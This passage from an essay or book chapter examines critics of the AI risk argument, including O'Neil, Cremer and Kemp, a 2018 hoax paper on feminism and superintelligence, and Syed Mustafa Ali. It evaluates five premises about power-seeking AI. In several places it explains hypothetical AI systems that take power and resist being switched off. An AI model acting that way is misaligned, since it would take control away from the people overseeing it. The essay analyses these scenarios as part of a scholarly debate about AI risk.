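He cites OpenAI, which he calls the most prominent AI risk organisation, as evidence that distrust is reasonable. In his view, practically every credible argument about AI risk implied that OpenAI's founding mission was exactly the wrong thing to do. It had begun in 2015 by promising to share its work widely, which makes little sense if nobody knows how to control advanced AI. Anyone who had used the arguments about AI risk to predict how worried people would spend their money would have been badly wrong.

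This is a good reason to be wary of organisations that say they are worried, but a poor reason to ignore the arguments, because Hoffman could see that OpenAI's plan was inconsistent with them only by knowing what they implied. The example also makes premise 5 more likely. If people who say that advanced AI is dangerous build it anyway, there is less reason to expect that someone will stop a dangerous system.

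Several commenters thought Hoffman had been too generous to O'Neil. One argued that refusing to be persuaded makes sense for a person who can't evaluate an argument, but that O'Neil confidently declares her own group correct rather than saying she can't judge. Hoffman answered that he had in mind not only this inability but also the use of such stories to hold coalitions together.

The same commenter accepted examining motives, but objected that O'Neil attributes traits to whole groups instead of describing their incentives. She could have proposed a mechanism that somebody could check, such as that optimists are more likely to become entrepreneurs, and so entrepreneurs are likely to overestimate what technology will do.

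Another exchange included the complaint that O'Neil's side had given up the intellectual contest and her opponents had given up the social one, so neither really criticised the other. Hoffman wanted insiders to explain why they thought their way of organising things was good and why they felt comfortable holding so much power. He doubted this would win over O'Neil, but he expected it to attract better critics.

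### What a speaker's interests can show

A speaker's interests matter most when the listener has to take their word for something. Suppose an AI company announces that its unreleased model is extremely powerful. Outsiders should discount the claim, because they can't test the model and the company would benefit from the claim even if it were false. If the company instead admits that its model failed a safety test, and loses money by delaying the release, the admission deserves more weight than an ordinary announcement. If it publishes evidence that its rivals can check, its motives matter much less.

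O'Neil's treatment of Musk comes close to a proper test of this kind. She suggests that cynics might see his warnings as a ploy to sell his services as a mediator between humans and a superintelligent AI. That is a specific interest, and one could ask whether he would have given the same warnings without it. His race and sex are much weaker evidence, because people of the same race and sex have opposite financial interests in AI and hold opposite views about it. One of Hoffman's commenters also doubted O'Neil's demographics and guessed that many American women and people of colour fear machines displacing humanity, which survey data can test.

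A critic can sort the camps without guessing who is in them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts from the technology investor Marc Andreessen, the research institute DAIR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction. MIRI's texts present AI itself as the main agent of scientific progress, while Andreessen treats technology as the source of economic growth and DAIR treats it as political and dependent on context. Readers can check this classification against the texts.

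Discounting a speaker because of their motives, like any debunking argument, cannot show that their forecast is false. People are especially tempted to look for motives behind forecasts because nobody can yet check them against events. All four of O'Neil's groups have interests, including her own, which she says is underrepresented at the new data science institutes. If an interest were enough to refute a forecast, it would refute both the forecast that there will be a singularity and the forecast that there won't.

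Premise 1 is a forecast that people will build very capable systems, so people's motives are direct evidence about it. It becomes more likely if some of the richest people in the world want such systems and can pay for them. O'Neil's description of money and ambition in Silicon Valley therefore lends some support to an argument she dismisses. Premise 3 is about whether training gives a system the intended goals, which does not depend on what billionaires believe.

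A forecaster's track record is often a better guide to their reliability than their motives. Milan Griffes (2023), in a forum thread on *How effective altruists ignored risk*, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on the Future Fund, a charity that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen doubted that the fund's staff and associates could predict dangers to humanity, because they had not foreseen the collapse of FTX, which destroyed the fund. Jan Kulveit, replying to a similar argument in the thread, pointed out that investors with billions at stake, such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, had also missed the problem. That weakens Cowen's comparison. Even if the comparison held, it would only bear on how far to trust one group of forecasters, and someone else could still make the same forecast for better reasons.

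### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside the field

O'Neil wrote as an outsider about people who fear AI. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote from inside the field, and they also noted who belonged to it and who paid for it. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

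Cremer and Kemp criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, which sees value in exploring enhanced or posthuman forms of life; total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future can matter most in deciding what to do. They thought few people held all three views. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were male. But Cremer and Kemp state that being unrepresentative "says nothing" about whether the approach is right or wrong.

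They have other reasons to care about it. One is that if moral questions are unsettled, a small group should not choose which risks everyone else must run. They also cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group of better individuals. This connects the make-up of a field to the quality of its forecasts, which O'Neil's essay doesn't do. But it doesn't show which way a narrow group will be wrong, and such a group might underestimate the danger from AI.

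Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's reasoning, arguing that it ranks AI above better-documented dangers partly because a speculative danger lets people tell a complete story about how everyone dies. They point out that the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years, relied on a survey of machine learning researchers that is of doubtful value for this purpose. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative of those for the major risks in his book. These points lower confidence in his estimate, but they do not identify a false premise.

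Cremer and Kemp go further in criticizing technological determinism, the assumption that nobody can stop an important technology. Writers on existential risk often assume this, and so recommend making advanced AI safe instead of not building it. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification, which the United States tried to use in the Vietnam War. A 1976 convention against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. If governments can do the same with AI, premise 1 is less likely than its defenders suppose. Cremer and Kemp still call developing advanced AI a particularly risky course of action, and they ask why the field so rarely considers a moratorium.

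Cremer described what happened before publication in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* ("EA" is effective altruism). The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they expected them to disagree. She wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers engaged carefully with the arguments. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that offending important funders would cost the field money. Cremer said she did not know whether that fear was justified.

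Funders replied in the comments on the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to find money for critical work. Another grant-maker said that such criticism would not count against the pair or their institutions. A third said that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for Open Philanthropy. One commenter found the paper poorly argued, asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and said that funders should reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if believed. Others objected strongly to that last suggestion, saying that people should argue against bad ideas, not suppress them. The paper did come out, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished it as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

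Fear of retaliation by funders can distort the apparent state of expert opinion even if no funder would have retaliated, though whether one would have matters for judging blame. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers in a hypothetical field doubt its main argument, and 30 of those 40 keep quiet to protect their grants. A reader who counts published opinions will find 60 supporters and 10 doubters, and will conclude that about 86% of the field agrees when the true figure is 60%. She should trust the apparent consensus less, but she still has to find out whether the doubters have a good argument.

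## A hoax paper on feminism and superintelligence (2018)

In October 2018 James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian, who taught philosophy at Portland State University, announced that they had spent about a year sending fake papers to academic journals in gender studies and related fields. They called these fields "grievance studies" and wanted to show that the journals would publish almost anything that suited their politics. One of the fakes, which they sent to the journal Feminist Theory under the name Stephanie Moore, was about the danger of superintelligence.

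The hoax raises a fair worry about the work of sincere critics. If reviewers in these fields can't tell a good argument about AI from a bad one, publication in a respected journal is little evidence that a feminist criticism of the AI risk argument is sound.

### The argument in Stephanie Moore's name

*Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* takes its central idea, the "masculine imaginary", from the philosopher Luce Irigaray. The paper describes it as a rigid, linear and destructive way of thinking that silences women, with science as its best example. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose did not believe this argument, so it is simpler to attribute it to Moore.

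Moore begins by arguing that an AI system learns about culture by absorbing it, prejudices included. She cites a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who found that ordinary machine learning picks up stereotypes from text. She adds that AI laboratories are mostly male and value mastery of technology. In her view, a superintelligence built in such a laboratory would inherit the masculine imaginary, and as it improved itself it would remove other ways of thinking as inefficient or mistaken.

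She then turns to the control problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI more capable than people is good for them. Her main source is a chapter, then forthcoming, by Émile Torres, who has since become a prominent critic of people who make the AI risk argument. Torres thought superintelligence would destroy humanity, subjugate it or save it, and hoped for rescue by a "friendly supersingleton", a benevolent AI that would govern the world. It would end wars and repair the environment. It would also watch everybody so closely that Torres compared the arrangement to a panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard can see every inmate.

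Moore replies that men have long described their rule over women, colonised peoples and sexual minorities as protection. She predicts that a superintelligence will learn to control others if its makers try to control it.

She claims that white men are losing their hold over women and minorities and are building AI partly to get it back. In her account, they fear superintelligence because it could treat them as they have treated others. The journalist Kielos-Marçal (2024) later made a similar claim in earnest in *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence*.

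Moore takes her remedy from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. She follows the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that Frankenstein's crime was to abandon his creature, not to make it. The creature was benevolent until misery made it a fiend. Moore concludes that AI researchers should make room for empathy, emotion and the knowledge of people whom science has excluded. Her concrete suggestions are to have more women in AI development and to encourage men to "lean out" of it. The rest of her advice is mostly vague, such as "We need more fluidity."

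### How it bears on the five premises

Moore never denies that superintelligence could be catastrophic. She accepts the conclusion of the AI risk argument and blames the catastrophe on masculinity.

On premise 1, that people will build very capable systems, she quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence correctly and cites several authors who expect such a system this century. She complains that the definition uses masculine terms, but doesn't identify them or offer better ones. Her claim that powerful men want AI to regain control would, if true, make premise 1 slightly more likely, as O'Neil's description of rich futurists does.

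The paper never examines premise 2, that the systems will be agents with long-term goals. Instead, it compares them to Frankenstein's creature, which talks, suffers and takes revenge. A reader who accepts the comparison has already granted that the machine will have purposes of its own.

Moore comes closest to the technical argument on premise 3, which says that training does not reliably give systems the goals their makers intend. Bias learned from text supports this premise a little, because the system has acquired something its developers did not ask for. But learning to associate women with the home more than with careers does not give a program the aim of ruling people. Moore's prediction that attempts at control will teach a machine to dominate is also a testable claim about training. Carlsmith's worry about punishing a system for lying is distantly related, but he explains how the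 training would backfire, while Moore moves from the word "control" to the history of patriarchy without describing any process in the machine.

Moore's worst mistake concerns premise 4. She thinks an AI will improve itself ruthlessly because its makers have programmed it to value mastery and self-improvement. But if instrumental convergence holds, nobody has to program a desire for greater ability, and her remedy fails. A superintelligence that wanted above all to comfort the excluded would comfort more of them if it had more power and nobody could turn it off. Moore gives no reason to think power is useful only for masculine goals.

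Moore's paper does contain an actual objection to premise 4, quoted from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He wrote that people who fear AI takeovers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker meant that intelligent machines need not want to take over. Moore uses the line as evidence of male anxiety, and shortly afterwards lists Pinker among thinkers worried about AI risk.

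She asserts premise 5, that people could fail to stop such a system, without arguing for it. She writes that Frankenstein's creature could die, but that a superintelligence "cannot be destroyed".

Another problem with explaining the researchers' fear by their sex and race is that the argument, if it worked, would discredit the warnings Moore relies on for her own belief that a dangerous superintelligence may be coming.

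Moore's criticism of Torres's proposed world government is stronger. She argues that somebody has to decide what counts as human flourishing before an AI can impose it, and that a system that watches everyone could preserve its designers' prejudices. This is a reasonable effects objection to a particular remedy, but it doesn't address the five premises, and it concerns only one author's proposal. Apart from Bostrom's definition, nearly everything Moore quotes from people who fear superintelligence comes from Torres's chapter, and a plan for an all-seeing AI ruler is not representative of what alignment researchers want.

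Dismissing even this point because it came from a hoax would commit the genetic fallacy. Hoaxers can write a true sentence by accident or by copying it from someone who meant it. Moore quotes Alison Adam accurately and at length on AI systems that place women near the bottom of a hierarchy of knowers. But unlike Adam, who had examined Cyc and Soar, Moore does not examine any program.

The published summaries of the paper are less reliable than its quotations. The hoaxers say Moore concludes that people should program AI with irrational knowledge and give it control over humanity, but the text they posted contains no such proposal. Moore does say that an AI ruler able to accommodate every point of view would have to be "fundamentally irrational". However, she objects to having such a ruler, and writes near the end that people do not need a superintelligent instrument of control.

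### The letter from Feminist Theory

In the journal's letter to Moore, dated 17 July 2018, an administrative assistant wrote that two experts had reviewed the paper, felt it was "a strong piece", and suggested minor revisions. The journal invited her to revise and resubmit it. The only comment below the letter was a request to shorten the paper and follow the journal's requirements.

*Feminist Theory* never accepted the paper. *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, the 2018 Areo essay that announced the project, lists the paper's status as "Revise and Resubmit". The authors' page with the text describes it as awaiting a decision after passing the first round. They estimate that journals eventually publish 70–80% of papers that reach this stage, but even if that is right for ordinary papers, this one had only received an invitation to revise.

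The source for the letter is the authors' own page. They removed the names, and the page includes no fuller report from either reviewer. The reviewers may have had nothing else to say, or they may have said more only to the editors.

It is also unclear which version the reviewers read. The web pages in the posted reference list are listed as accessed on 17 July 2018, the day of the decision. The reviewers must have received the paper earlier, so somebody seems to have changed at least the references afterwards, and the authors may have revised the argument too. Mikko Lagerspetz, a sociologist at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, noticed the same problem with the project as a whole. Lagerspetz (2020) writes that the correspondence shows some papers changed a great deal during review, but that the authors posted only the final version of each.

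If the posted text is close to what the reviewers saw, the letter is still rather damning. As far as the letter shows, nobody asked Moore why a machine would need a masculine outlook to seek power, or told her that Pinker is not afraid of AI. Her paper also contained no invented data that might have misled the reviewers, and one who knew the AI risk argument could have found the errors by reading it.

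But the same journal, Feminist Theory, reviewed and rejected another of the fakes, according to New Discourses, which hosts the papers. That paper adapted part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* into a call for solidarity among feminists. One reviewer was "extremely sympathetic" to its argument and politics but could not recommend publishing it in that form. The social work journal Affilia accepted the paper.

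### Twenty papers and how many attempts

Moore's paper was part of a second attempt. In 2017 Boghossian and Lindsay published a nonsensical article about the penis as a social construct, but it appeared in a weak journal that charged a publication fee, after a masculinity studies journal had rejected it. They accepted that this proved little about gender studies. With Pluckrose, they decided to aim for the best journals they could, pay no fees, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked.

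Their early efforts failed, and by November 2017 they had concluded that leading journals in these fields would almost certainly not publish obvious hoaxes. So they read more of the literature, followed the reviewers' advice and wrote papers that looked more genuine. For each paper, they started from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, then searched for existing scholarship to support it.

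The *So to Speak* podcast, from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, gives the usual totals. The three submitted 20 papers. When the hoax became public, journals had accepted seven and published four of those, another seven were "still in play", and the three had given up on six. *Airing Grievances* (Reilly, 2021) adds that the journals later retracted the accepted papers.

Those totals are correct, but they count papers, and the authors could send a paper to one journal after another until one accepted it. Lagerspetz went through the correspondence on the project's website and counted submissions instead. He found that the authors had submitted 19 manuscripts a total of 28 times and received 21 final decisions. Seven decisions were acceptances, so two-thirds of the submissions that reached a decision failed. One acceptance was for a piece of poetic writing that no reviewer had assessed.

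Even 28 is probably too low. The authors' fact sheet, also on New Discourses, lists 48 new submissions, and Lagerspetz suggests the difference comes from early attempts whose correspondence they did not post. On that count, journals accepted about 15% of submissions. This figure is better treated as a lower limit than as a success rate, because several papers were still under consideration when the authors had to stop.

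They stopped because one paper had attracted too much attention. It described "rape culture" among dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon, and the journal Gender, Place and Culture had chosen it as one of twelve leading pieces for its 25th anniversary. In July 2018 a Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship highlighted it. Journalists then looked for its supposed author and could not find her.

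### An experiment without a comparison

The hoaxers conceded that their study was not "particularly controlled". Lagerspetz considers this a fatal flaw. They did not send comparable fakes to journals in other fields, so nobody can tell from their results whether gender studies journals are easier to fool than economics or physics journals. He points out that the Bogdanoff brothers got papers that may have been nonsense into respected physics journals, and that journals across all fields retract about 1,500 articles a year.

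He also asks what the hoax was really testing. By his count, the 11 manuscripts that reached reviewers received 37 reports, which averaged about 1,000 words and suggested 97 further works to read. One reviewer praised how carefully a revision had followed the comments. He thinks the three hoaxers, who had trained in mathematics, philosophy and history, mainly showed that educated people can learn to write an acceptable paper in a neighbouring field if reviewers teach them how. In the abstract of his longer article, *“The Grievance Studies Affair” Project* (2020), he writes that the boundary between a serious paper and a hoax gradually blurred.

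That criticism is good but not quite as damaging as he thinks. The hoaxers did not hide the reviewers' help. In their essay, they mention more than 40 reviewer reports and treat them as the main evidence, because they think the reviewers were steering them towards more bias. If people can learn to write acceptable papers for conclusions they consider ridiculous, it matters whether the training improved the arguments or only made them sound right. Moore's paper sounds right because it has the vocabulary and the references, but its treatment of premise 4 is wrong throughout.

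Lagerspetz's other findings apply less directly to Moore's paper. Journals that accepted a hoax paper had an average impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal, of 0.891, compared with 1.583 for those that rejected one. Feminist Theory fell between them, with a self-reported 1.268. He also found that papers with invented observations were the most likely to be accepted, since reviewers usually can't check whether someone really spent nearly 1,000 hours watching dogs, as the dog-park paper claimed. That is a reasonable excuse for that paper's reviewers, but not for the reviewers of Moore's.

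Other critics accuse the hoaxers of exaggerating. According to a reviewer's report on *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, Geoff Cole argues that it is false to say journals accepted sections of *Mein Kampf* with a few words replaced. The report also describes a second charge, that the hoaxers claimed acceptances for absurd or abhorrent proposals that journals had not accepted. Their own essay gives some support for this charge. They wrote that the idea of making privileged students sit on the floor in chains "was accepted", but the paper containing it received three decisions of "reject and resubmit". They meant that no reviewer had objected to the chains. The summary of Moore's paper, with its AI ruler, is a similar overstatement. The three defended their method in a journal, and Cole replied in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*.

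### Consent, politics and the authors' defence

The editors and reviewers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Lagerspetz argues that ethical experiments require the subjects' consent, or at least a design that does them no harm. Portland State University found that Boghossian had done research on human subjects without the approval its rules required. The invented observations led to a separate accusation of data fabrication, which the Embassy of Good Science's *‘The Grievance Studies Affair’ and Accusations of Data Fabrication* uses as a case study in research ethics.

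The authors replied that deception was necessary to the investigation, and that they went public when continuing would have meant lying to journalists. They turned down four invitations to review papers, because accepting would have let them influence real scholarship. In Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), Lindsay and Pluckrose call the project an audit.

"Audit" suits the project better than "experiment". An auditor who finds that a bank has approved several fictitious loans has found something wrong at that bank without having to visit any others. But the audit doesn't show that the bank is worse than its competitors, much less that all its customers are frauds. The authors respect this limit in their essay, which says that most scholarship is sound and that the results do not show all scholars of gender or race to be corrupt. But their fact sheet says there is very little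 reason to think that work in these fields can produce knowledge about the world, which seven acceptances cannot establish.

Some gender scholars questioned the hoaxers' motives. In a post on the London School of Economics blog, Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) placed the hoax in a longer history of attacks on research into gender, sexuality and race. Lagerspetz notes that the hoaxers did not disclose who funded the project, and suggests looking for the funders in the conservative movement against gender studies. He gives no evidence for this, and the hoaxers describe themselves as left-leaning liberals. If he is right, readers would have more reason to distrust the hoaxers' summaries, but that would not change what the reviewers wrote.

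The scholars had accepted that their fields are political but denied that this is a defect. In the comments on the LSE's blog, one of the hoaxers answered that this confirmed the complaint. Whether it is a defect depends on the question. A reviewer with strong views about domination is well placed to notice that Torres's benevolent dictator might not be benevolent to everyone. But those views don't help her judge whether power would be useful to a machine, and they may make her less inclined to check an answer she likes.

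### What one journal's letter can show

The letter covers only two reviewers and one paper, but it suggests that a manuscript about superintelligence could get through a first round of review at a serious feminist journal without anybody testing its account of AI. This would not be very surprising, and an AI journal might do no better with a paper on Irigaray. Editors look for reviewers who know their journal's subject, and few scholars of feminist theory in 2018 had read much about instrumental convergence.

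A reader deciding how much to trust sincere papers in such journals needs to know what share of bad papers and what share of good papers the journals accept. The hoax gives at best a rough estimate of the first. Suppose a journal accepts a third of the bad papers it receives. If it also accepts a third of the good ones, a reader can't infer anything about a paper's quality from its publication. If it accepts two-thirds of the good ones, publication doubles the odds that a paper is good. Boghossian and his colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they submitted only papers they considered bad.

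When judging sincere criticism of AI risk, then, it makes sense to give peer review at these journals little weight on technical points and to read the argument itself. A scholar who believed all of Moore's paper would be wrong about premise 4 for the same reason Moore is, and would have the same good point about the surveillance.

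## Syed Mustafa Ali on existential risk as a white and imperial anxiety (2019)

Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University in Britain, made a sincere argument similar to Stephanie Moore's claim that white men want AI because they are losing power over everyone else. He published *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* in Zygon, a journal of religion and science, in March 2019, five months after the hoax became public. Ali (2019) argued that warnings about existential risk from AI help to preserve white dominance while other people are challenging it. He had presented a version of the paper at a conference in April 2018, so he did not get the idea from Moore.

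### Geraci on the religion in robotics books

Ali begins with the work of Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both express alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and a belief that people will receive purified bodies to live in it.

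Geraci's main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set out the parallel in more detail. Moravec and Kurzweil separate mind from body as sharply as software from hardware. They are frustrated that brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect intelligent computation to spread across the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire", which people will join by uploading their minds into machines. The order of events is also similar. In one Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it, and in Apocalyptic AI, machines create a paradise on earth before they replace biological life.

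This theory is mainly about hope. O'Neil's example of an enthusiast was Kurzweil, and people who make the AI risk argument think the future Kurzweil looks forward to could kill everyone. Ali nevertheless treats talk of existential risk as part of the same movement. He has some basis for this, because Bostrom wrote an introduction to transhumanism as well as *Superintelligence*. But Ali cites only the introduction, and he never sets out the argument that a machine might take power.

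### From religion to race

Ali accepts much of Geraci's comparison but objects to the word "our" in his claim that Apocalyptic AI reflects "many of our traditionally religious concerns". Ali asks who "we" are. He found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. He follows the scholar Vincent Lloyd, who holds that race and religion are so entangled that every study of one has to be a study of both.

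Ali's own argument has roughly five steps:

1. "The world" means the global order that Europeans began to build after 1492, with the West at its core and everyone else at its edge.
2. The people at the core called themselves Christian, then European, then white, then Western. Under each name they treated themselves as fully human and the people they conquered as less than human.
3. When nonwhite people contest this ranking, white people become anxious. Ali calls this "White Crisis". His examples of its literature run from Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) to Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He sees Donald Trump's election, Brexit and the rise of the far right as one response to its latest return.
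4. Transhumanism is another response. As others win recognition as human, white people try to become more than human, which keeps the distance between them. Ali calls this "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor for a procedure that keeps producing the same ranking from new ideas.
5. Fear of the end of the world should therefore be understood in relation to the end of white supremacy. Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk amount to a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for keeping white hegemony.

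Ali's second step draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. *Whose Safety?* (2026) also uses her work to connect calls to prevent extinction with the subjugation of Black people.

Ali is careful to say only that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism, and he accepts that the movement has other sources. He is less careful in his conclusion, where he writes that the way to think about whether Apocalyptic AI is possible or plausible is political, and "not philosophical, theological, or scientific". For a reader who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, this is the most important claim in the paper, but Ali barely argues for it. An engineer can test whether a system resists being switched off, and the answer does not depend on who holds power.

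### What each piece of evidence would have to show

Ali says it is "empirically demonstrable" that the Apocalyptic AI community is predominantly white, male and Western. He cites two of his own papers and two 2010 blog posts by the rhetorician Dale Carrico. Ali also mentions "Earth's Guardians", a 2017 article in the British edition of Wired, which has a photograph of six white Europeans who work on existential threats. He may well be right about the demographics. But to support his explanation, he would need to count the people who make the AI risk argument and compare them with similar people who don't. If AI researchers who dismiss the danger are just as white and male, whiteness cannot explain why the others are afraid.

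Ali's historical evidence centres on Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist. Christopher Columbus later held Joachim's views and saw himself as a liberator of Jerusalem. Several historians and critics have found traces of Joachim's ideas in modern writing about information technology, including the title of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Ali concludes that movements descended from Joachim, including Apocalyptic AI, seem to be implicated in the same mixture of race, religion and war.

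For this to work, Ali would have to show that AI researchers inherited hostility to Muslims along with the idea of historical ages. He doesn't, and he writes in his own notes that Joachim's three-part scheme persists in Hegel, in Auguste Comte's positivism and in Marxism. If descent from Joachim were enough to make a body of thought racist, much of critical theory would be open to the same charge as writing about AI.

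Ali also suggests that Apocalyptic AI is partly driven by a logic of war that goes back to the Crusades. Geraci had pointed to a more recent source, the fear of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Ali replies that Soviet communism was a brief enemy compared with Islam. But nuclear weapons also gave people a good reason, independent of the Crusades, to think that technology could destroy civilisation.

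### Whether timing shows a purpose

The evidence that looks strongest is that worry about AI spread in the 2010s, when white nationalism was also growing, but the main ideas behind that worry are older. Geraci and Robinson trace the technological singularity to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1958 and the "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good in 1966.

Ali could answer that those years belonged to an earlier White Crisis, which accompanied decolonisation and the civil rights movement. But he could give a similar answer for almost any date. He cites the geographer Alastair Bonnett's point that people have been hearing since early in the last century that the West is doomed. If some White Crisis is always under way or just past, every idea of the last hundred years coincides with one, including the ideas of Ali's allies. The coincidence is therefore not evidence of a connection.

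A better test, which Ali does not propose, would examine who fears AI most and when that fear rises. If he is right, people who worry about white decline should fear AI more than others who know as much about it, and fear of AI should follow politics more closely than it follows technical progress. Equally strong fear among well-informed researchers in Beijing or Nairobi would count against him, as would fear that rose after each major advance in AI regardless of what was happening to immigration.

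Even a real correlation would not show that the warnings exist in order to protect white power, because a group can benefit from something that doesn't exist for its sake. Ali calls the warnings a strategy but doesn't say whose strategy it is. To show a purpose, he would have to find people who spread the warnings with that aim, or some process by which the benefit keeps the warnings going, such as donors who gain from them and then fund more.

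It is also unclear that white people benefit. Transhumanism fits his theory fairly well, since people who could afford to enhance themselves would pull further ahead of everyone else. The AI risk argument fits badly, because its conclusion is that machines could disempower white people too, and its proponents usually want some of the most powerful companies in the West to be more careful, slow down or stop.

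Ali's best suggestion is that the warnings present the people who issue them as "white saviors", who take charge of a problem "arguably of their own making". This could be true, and one way to check is to look at who gained authority once governments took the warnings seriously. After the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, the countries that set up AI safety institutes included Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. As of 2025, no African country had one. That looks more like the influence of rich countries than of white ones. Ali wouldn't be satisfied with this, because he thinks that describing the world order as capitalist is incomplete at best, but he needs evidence that race explains something here that wealth does not.

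Ali's paper is mainly a debunking argument. It also contains an effects objection, that warnings of existential risk help keep white people dominant, and a scope objection to Geraci, who left out race and said little about Islam. None of the five premises depends on any of this. At most, the paper gives a reason to put less weight on Western experts' testimony.

Ali's redefinition of "the world" bears on Carlsmith's judgement that losing power to machines would be a catastrophe. People exploited by the present order might be glad to see it end. But a machine that took power from everyone would end more than that order, and Ali doesn't explain why exploited people should welcome that.

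Geraci took the criticism well. He and Robinson called it a "powerful remonstrance" and wrote that it showed how important critical race theory was to their field. They did not discuss whether talk of existential risk preserves white hegemony.

### The "God-spot" (2024)

Ali returned to the subject in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024) with a new framework, political theology, which studies how ideas about political power connect to ideas about God. He starts from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member, who defined the sovereign as whoever can decide that the law does not apply. Schmitt thought the modern state had inherited this position from an all-powerful God. Ali calls it the "God-spot" and argues that whiteness is trying to occupy it in the form of AI.

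His example is the United Nations' effort to agree on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which he says the United States, China and other powerful states have thwarted. This is a reasonable example of states placing themselves above the law, but a poor one of whiteness, because China is one of the two states he names.

The new article makes a bolder claim about what AI is than the scholar Yarden Katz, who had described it as a tool that serves white supremacy and as an ideology that resembles it. Ali proposes to think of AI *as* white supremacy, and as colonial in itself, so he asks whether anyone can decolonise it. One can test the claim that something is a tool of domination by looking at who uses it and what for. It is much harder to know what would count against Ali's claim. It seems to imply that researchers in Kenya who train a model to detect hate speech in Kiswahili are practising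 white supremacy, which is hard to believe.

The article also takes the danger more literally. Ali thinks some people are positioning AI to take over the surveillance, control and even extermination of human beings. He disagrees with Dan McQuillan, another critic, who had written that AI is better described as "supercharged bureaucracy" than as an apocalyptic technology. Ali ends by offering the Butlerian Jihad, the human revolt against thinking machines in the background of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, as a way to imagine a future confrontation with AI.

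That is closer to the AI risk argument than anything in the 2019 paper, but Ali's AI would carry out a project of domination, while premise 3 is that an AI system might not do what its makers want. Better alignment would reduce the danger in premise 3 and could make the one Ali describes worse.

In the same article, Ali criticises the scholars Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian for describing an "AI Empire" that holds itself together, which he says hides the roles of people in different positions. This is a good objection, but it also applies to Ali. He writes that whiteness migrates, morphs and tries to become God, but rarely names a person or company that does any of these things.

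### Empire as labour, land and data

Other critics who compare AI to colonialism are much more specific. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac used decolonial theory to identify applications of AI that repeat colonial patterns. Their remedies include critical technical practice, which is Agre's proposal to combine building with criticism, and "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of the industry learn from people at its margins.

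The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, makes the comparison with empire through reporting. She describes Kenyan workers who read accounts of violence and sexual abuse to help filter OpenAI's systems, communities in Chile that objected to data centres because of the water they would use, and companies that took the work of writers and artists without asking. She likens this to empires claiming resources and labour that were not theirs. She adds that AI companies, like empires, justify themselves with a mission, saying they have to get there first because someone worse might. In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance, argues that AI is deepening the inequality between rich and poor countries that colonialism left behind.

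Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that countries in the Global North host about 75% of the world's supercomputers and that Africa hosts less than 1%. Africa also has about 2% of the world's data centres. They argue that this "computational poverty" forces African countries to depend on foreign systems, and call the result a new form of digital colonialism. Their examples of foreign investment include Huawei's plan to spend $430 million on African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the company G42.

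The comparison to empire has limits. Microsoft did not conquer Kenya's government, and a data centre may bring benefits that a colonial mine did not. Critics can answer that a country with no computing power of its own has little choice about whose offer to accept. People can test the comparison against wages, contracts and water permits, and could find that it holds in one place and fails in another. Ali's version leaves much less room for such tests. The companies involved are Chinese as well as American, which is no problem for an account of corporate and state power but is awkward for one based on whiteness.

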